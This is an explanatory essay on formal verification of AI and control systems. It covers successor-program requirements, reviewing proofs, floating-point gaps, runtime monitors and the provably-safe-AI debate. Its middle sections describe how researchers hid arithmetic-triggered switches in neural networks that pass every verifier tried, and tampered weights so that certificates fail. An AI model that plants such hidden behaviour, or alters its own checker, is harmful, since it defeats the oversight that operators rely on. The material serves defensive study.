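Suppose an AI system regularly rewrites the thermostat program for the industrial oven in the earlier proof, and the owner requires that "no successor of this program ever causes harm". The owner can make this requirement checkable in several ways, each with a tradeoff.

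**Bounding a quantity** can turn "causes harm" into "lets the oven exceed 200 degrees". This leaves out other harms, such as fumes or a spoiled batch. In the earlier model, where the program reads the temperature at least every 10 units of time, the oven stays within this limit if the program never turns the heater on at a reading above 193.95 degrees. This condition concerns single decisions and contains no differential equation, but it also forbids some harmless decisions, such as heating briefly at 195 degrees. It is still undecidable for arbitrary programs because it contains "never".

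The next version **adds a time limit**: "In its first 1,000 control cycles, the program never turns the heater on at a reading above 193.95 degrees." If each cycle runs a limited number of instructions and the sensor has finitely many readings, an algorithm can decide whether this is true of any given program. The claim doesn't cover later cycles, so a program that first misbehaves in cycle 1,001 passes. The owner can extend the guarantee by restarting the program with cleared memory every 1,000 cycles, but each restart erases whatever the program has learned about the oven.

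The check may also be slow. A sensor with 1,024 possible readings allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ different sequences over 1,000 cycles, so a solver has to reason about many of them at once. Even for a program without inputs, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program up to the limit. Otherwise, a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, uses this type of limit and caps the computation in each transaction.

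**Restrict the class of programs.** The owner can require every successor to be a ReLU network N whose only input is the current temperature T, with the heater on exactly when the output is positive. The requirement becomes

∀T ( 193.95 < T ∧ T ≤ 200 → N(T) ≤ 0 ).

This is a formula of linear real arithmetic, and a network verifier can decide it. Since the network has no memory, the result covers any number of cycles. But the class excludes every program that uses past readings, for example to adjust to an oven that heats unusually fast, even if that program is safe.

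Pérez-Acle recommends wording a requirement so that an observable action by the program can establish compliance. An example is "the program records a successful sensor test before it first turns on the heater". An observer can confirm this by watching the program, and nothing the program does later can change the result. The requirement guarantees only that the test took place, so a program can meet it and still overheat the oven an hour later.

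The owner can also allow successors of any form but **require a proof** that each one never turns the heater on above 193.95 degrees. A fixed checker confirms the proof before the successor is installed. George Necula introduced this method, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. It lets the owner again say "no successor" and "ever" about overheating, because every installed version meets the condition for as long as it runs. However, the owner cannot install safe programs for which nobody finds a proof, and an urgent repair may have to wait while the AI system searches for one. The proof must also show that the program cannot alter the checker or install a successor that the checker has not approved, since otherwise the guarantee would cover only the first version.

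## Judging what a finished proof covers

When a supplier describes a braking system as "formally verified", someone has proved some formula about some model. A reviewer has to find out which formula and which model. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, separates the properties people want, the specification that should ensure them, the implementation, and reality. Each step from one to the next is a place where a proof can lose touch with what people wanted. A review can follow the same route:

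1. Read the formula that the prover received, and check that it expresses the requirement.
2. List the assumptions under which it holds.
3. Find out which program checked the certificate, and for which version of the system.
4. Compare the model with the machine.

The advertised claim is often broader than the formula the proof establishes. A robustness proof may cover only small changes to a single photograph, and a safety proof may cover only the first ten seconds. The reviewer should rerun the proof with a deliberately bad controller, which will also pass if the specification is vacuous.

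Some assumptions appear before the implication arrow, others appear in the ranges of the variables or in the evolution domain of a differential equation, and a few appear nowhere in the formula. For example, the braking formula does not define x as the position of the front bumper. If the software takes x from a roof antenna two metres behind the bumper, the proof is still valid, but the car can still hit the obstacle.

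The third step can turn up a gap even in careful work. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used the proof assistant Rocq to verify a method for certifying neural networks. A separate Python program, which nobody has verified, issues the certificates. Murray states this and lists the axioms about matrices that the proof assumes. A buyer can reasonably ask a supplier for the same two disclosures. The buyer should also ask whether anyone has retrained or compressed the network since the proof, because either change would produce a different network.

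### Computer arithmetic

Most of the proofs described so far are about real numbers, but computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not the next integer, 16,777,217. A computer that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in this format therefore gets 0. It gets 1 if it does the subtraction first or uses the 64-bit format.

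This can affect the braking car if the software stores x and m as Earth-centred coordinates, which can be around 6.4 million metres. At that size, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are half a metre apart, so each position can be wrong by up to 25 centimetres and the gap between them by up to 50. If the software stores the 40-metre gap directly, the rounding error is only a few millionths of a metre.

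Rounding can also break a property that is obvious in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version can decrease. At x = 15 it returns 0.9375, and at x = 15.00000286 it returns about 0.93749994. When the computer adds 1 to the second x, it rounds the result up because 32-bit numbers just above 16 are spaced twice as widely as those just below it, so the denominator grows by more than x does.

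### Verified networks that failed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration that such errors can defeat a proof. They trained two small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed each of 64 test images until the verifier only just reported the network as robust. They had the verifier find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the class, then added tiny random changes to it, looking for one that made the running network classify the image differently. Across five standard ways of computing the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards, this worked in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with a fast method that rounds less accurately.

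The networks were ordinary, but the images were at the very edge of what the verifier would accept. Murray tested whether a more cautious certifier leaves enough margin to absorb rounding errors. This certifier was formally verified and calculated with exact fractions. It approves an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than Lε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the image and L limits how fast the lead can shrink. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. For changes of the usual size, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found none among the certified test images.

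The result changed when Murray tampered with the digit classifier's weights so that they add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but the rounding errors become about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, the search found a permitted alteration of the image that changed its class. When a network for small colour photographs was altered in the same way, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

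Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch in a network. One neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the rest of the network misbehaves if the result is 0. This network was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's switch depended on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware and the number of images processed at once. On one graphics card, that network was right 98.11% of the time with images in batches of ten and 0.11% of the time with single images.

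All eight verifiers tried on these networks missed the format switch and the hardest of the order switches. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the proof would still be about a different network from the one that is actually run.

Both attacks are sabotage, so if a supplier trained the network itself and the certified margins are ample, rounding is probably a minor concern compared with sensor error. But if the network comes from an unknown source, a proof over the reals does not protect against someone who knows what hardware the network will run on.

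To account for rounding error, Murray adds a second term to the certificate, so that the lead must also exceed the largest possible error anywhere in the permitted region. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and, on most networks, few valid ones. It takes milliseconds per image and assumes a standard rounding mode. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the number format and the order of operations, and having the verifier follow both exactly. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying changes up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the difference covers the rounding error.

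Verifying the program code directly would close the gap, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 tasks, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of tasks, the wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

### Exact answers about fixed-width numbers

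Floating-point numbers, like bounded integers, take only finitely many values. Leeser, Mukherjee and colleagues note in *Make it Real* that questions about floating-point formulas are therefore decidable in principle. But trying every value is impractical, since an aircraft network with five 32-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of input values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

Translating floating-point arithmetic into propositional logic bit by bit, as solvers do for integers, produces very large formulas. Leeser and colleagues instead rely on the floating-point standard's requirement that each operation return the exact result, rounded. For a 32-bit addition, their formula divides the exact sum z by the power of two just below its size and rounds the quotient to 23 binary places. The rounding needs whole numbers, but the rest is real arithmetic. The formula grows only in proportion to the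 original one, though each operation adds many cases for the possible sizes of z.

Many devices run quantised networks, which save time and energy by using short fixed-point numbers, often of 8 bits. After each sum, a quantised neuron rounds the result and clips it to the permitted range. This turns the two straight pieces of an ordinary ReLU into as many as 256 flat steps at 8 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, explain that these steps make the usual linear-programming methods extremely inefficient. With their improved encodings, SMT solvers ran up to a thousand times faster than with earlier ones.

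They also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and specialists believe that they are harder than NP-complete ones. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that many readers misread this result when they concluded that quantisation itself makes verification harder.

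| Network to verify | Linear specification | Specification about bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | – |
| Already stored in a fixed format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact fractions, with a fixed-point format to convert to | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact fractions, with any floating-point format to convert to | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

The harder cases arise because a short description can specify a very wide number format. Seven digits are enough to specify numbers a million bits long, and a counterexample would then take at least a million bits to write down. The algorithm for the fixed-point case reads such numbers one bit at a time and stores little more than the carries. Real chips use 8, 16 or 32 bits, so for them the extra difficulty comes mostly from the steps.

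Quantised networks help a reviewer because different machines can produce exactly the same results. Adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order, as long as nothing overflows. However, the proof has to be about the quantised version. Henzinger and colleagues cite a network that meets its specification at one precision but violates it at another.

### The braking car under review

The first and third steps are quick for the braking car. The formula is the braking sentence: if v² ≤ 2b(m − x) when braking starts, the bumper never passes m. Its certificate is the sum-of-squares identity, which a reviewer can check by hand. The remaining work is to examine the assumptions. At a speed of 20 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 40 metres, but an error in any of six assumptions increases the gap the car needs.

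| Assumption | Example of an error | Gap really needed |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² | they achieve 4.5 | 44.4 m |
| The brakes act at once | they act 0.2 s late | 44 m |
| The speed reading is exact | the true speed is 20.5 m/s | 42 m |
| The distance reading is exact | it is 0.5 m too long | 40.5 m |
| The obstacle stands still | it approaches at 1 m/s | 44 m |
| The computer's arithmetic is exact | 32-bit Earth-centred coordinates | up to 40.5 m |

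A 10% loss of braking is common. A 5% downhill slope is enough to cause it, because gravity reduces the car's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a car on this slope. If the car starts braking with exactly 40 metres left, it reaches the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

The first four errors together raise the gap to 51.3 metres. If the manufacturer can guarantee that the errors never exceed these sizes, the controller can allow for them. With v and g as the measured speed and gap, the condition becomes

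(v + 0.5)² ≤ 9(g − 0.5 − 0.2(v + 0.5)).

The old proof still works with worst-case values in place of the exact ones. The car now brakes 11 metres earlier than an ideal car would need to. The proof also now assumes that the car stays within these limits, which may not hold on a wet road.

A runtime monitor checks assumptions like these while the system operates, by testing whether any run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones. For the braking car, one condition is that the speed must have fallen by at least bt after t seconds. The ModelPlex framework derives such checks automatically from a dL model. The checks Ishii ran on Autoware's recorded drives were equivalent but written by hand.

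Suppose the monitor checks for a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the brakes achieve 4.5. The speed is then 0.05 m/s too high after 0.1 seconds and 0.2 m/s too high after 0.4 seconds. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the monitor cannot distinguish the fault from measurement error before 0.4 seconds have passed, and by then the car has travelled 7.6 metres. The monitor helps only if the car has a fallback that still works at that point, such as a second brake, or if the controller assumes weaker brakes at the next stop. It also misses some faults, such as a speed sensor that always reads 0.5 m/s too low, because a constant error cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from another.

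### Harms without a usable model

The car's list of assumptions is short because its physics is simple. Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed proofs for machines that synthesise DNA. These proofs would have to show that a sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A model would have to predict what an unfamiliar virus does inside a body, starting from detailed data about that body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, while a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

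Social harms are even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who repeats it and where, and a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context. Even with a perfect model, a proof about a design would not show that the physical machine matches the design, so someone would have to inspect the machine.

A narrower requirement, such as "the synthesiser rejects every sequence on this list of known pathogens", needs no model of the body, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list.

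Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model, one of which is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for those n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every tenth of a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so 99% assurance over that hour requires an ε below about 3 in 10 million. It is hard to see how anyone would estimate ε for a model of a chatbot's effect on its readers.

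One proposal is to represent people by a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them. For the braking car, a pedestrian might walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, which adds 8 metres to the 40-metre gap. This works well for movement, but in conversation people might do so many things with an answer that almost no answer would pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be right, but people cannot audit a model inside an AI system. Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, and would rather people studied the threats directly. For the car, the explicit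 list was plainly worth having. For social effects, Dalrymple and colleagues expect to rely on weaker models.

The other objection is about size. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. That claim needs qualifying in 2026, because Murray cites work that applies Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters. But those certificates cover small changes to one input, and a requirement such as "never helps anyone build a weapon" still has no formula.

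The two sides debated this in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), which proposes projects for the field. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would prove useful bounds for all the popular machine-learning methods, partly because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. A defender of the proposals answered that a proof can use intervals guaranteed to contain the true value. A critic replied that for a model with 405 billion parameters in 8-bit arithmetic, the intervals would become too wide to be useful.

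The defender agreed that simple intervals can widen in this way, but answered that nobody needs to verify the large network. The network can instead write a small program with a safety proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, and only that program runs. The critic thought this would be cripplingly uncompetitive, and Hatfield-Dodds likewise doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The proposal suits braking, where a few multiplications are enough, but leaves open how to handle tasks that only a large network can perform.

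One disagreement did lead to a bet, over the essay's suggestion to design a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would have verified such a design and built at least three of the locks by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started. Part of the difficulty is again the specification, which must define what counts as a pick. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would qualify.
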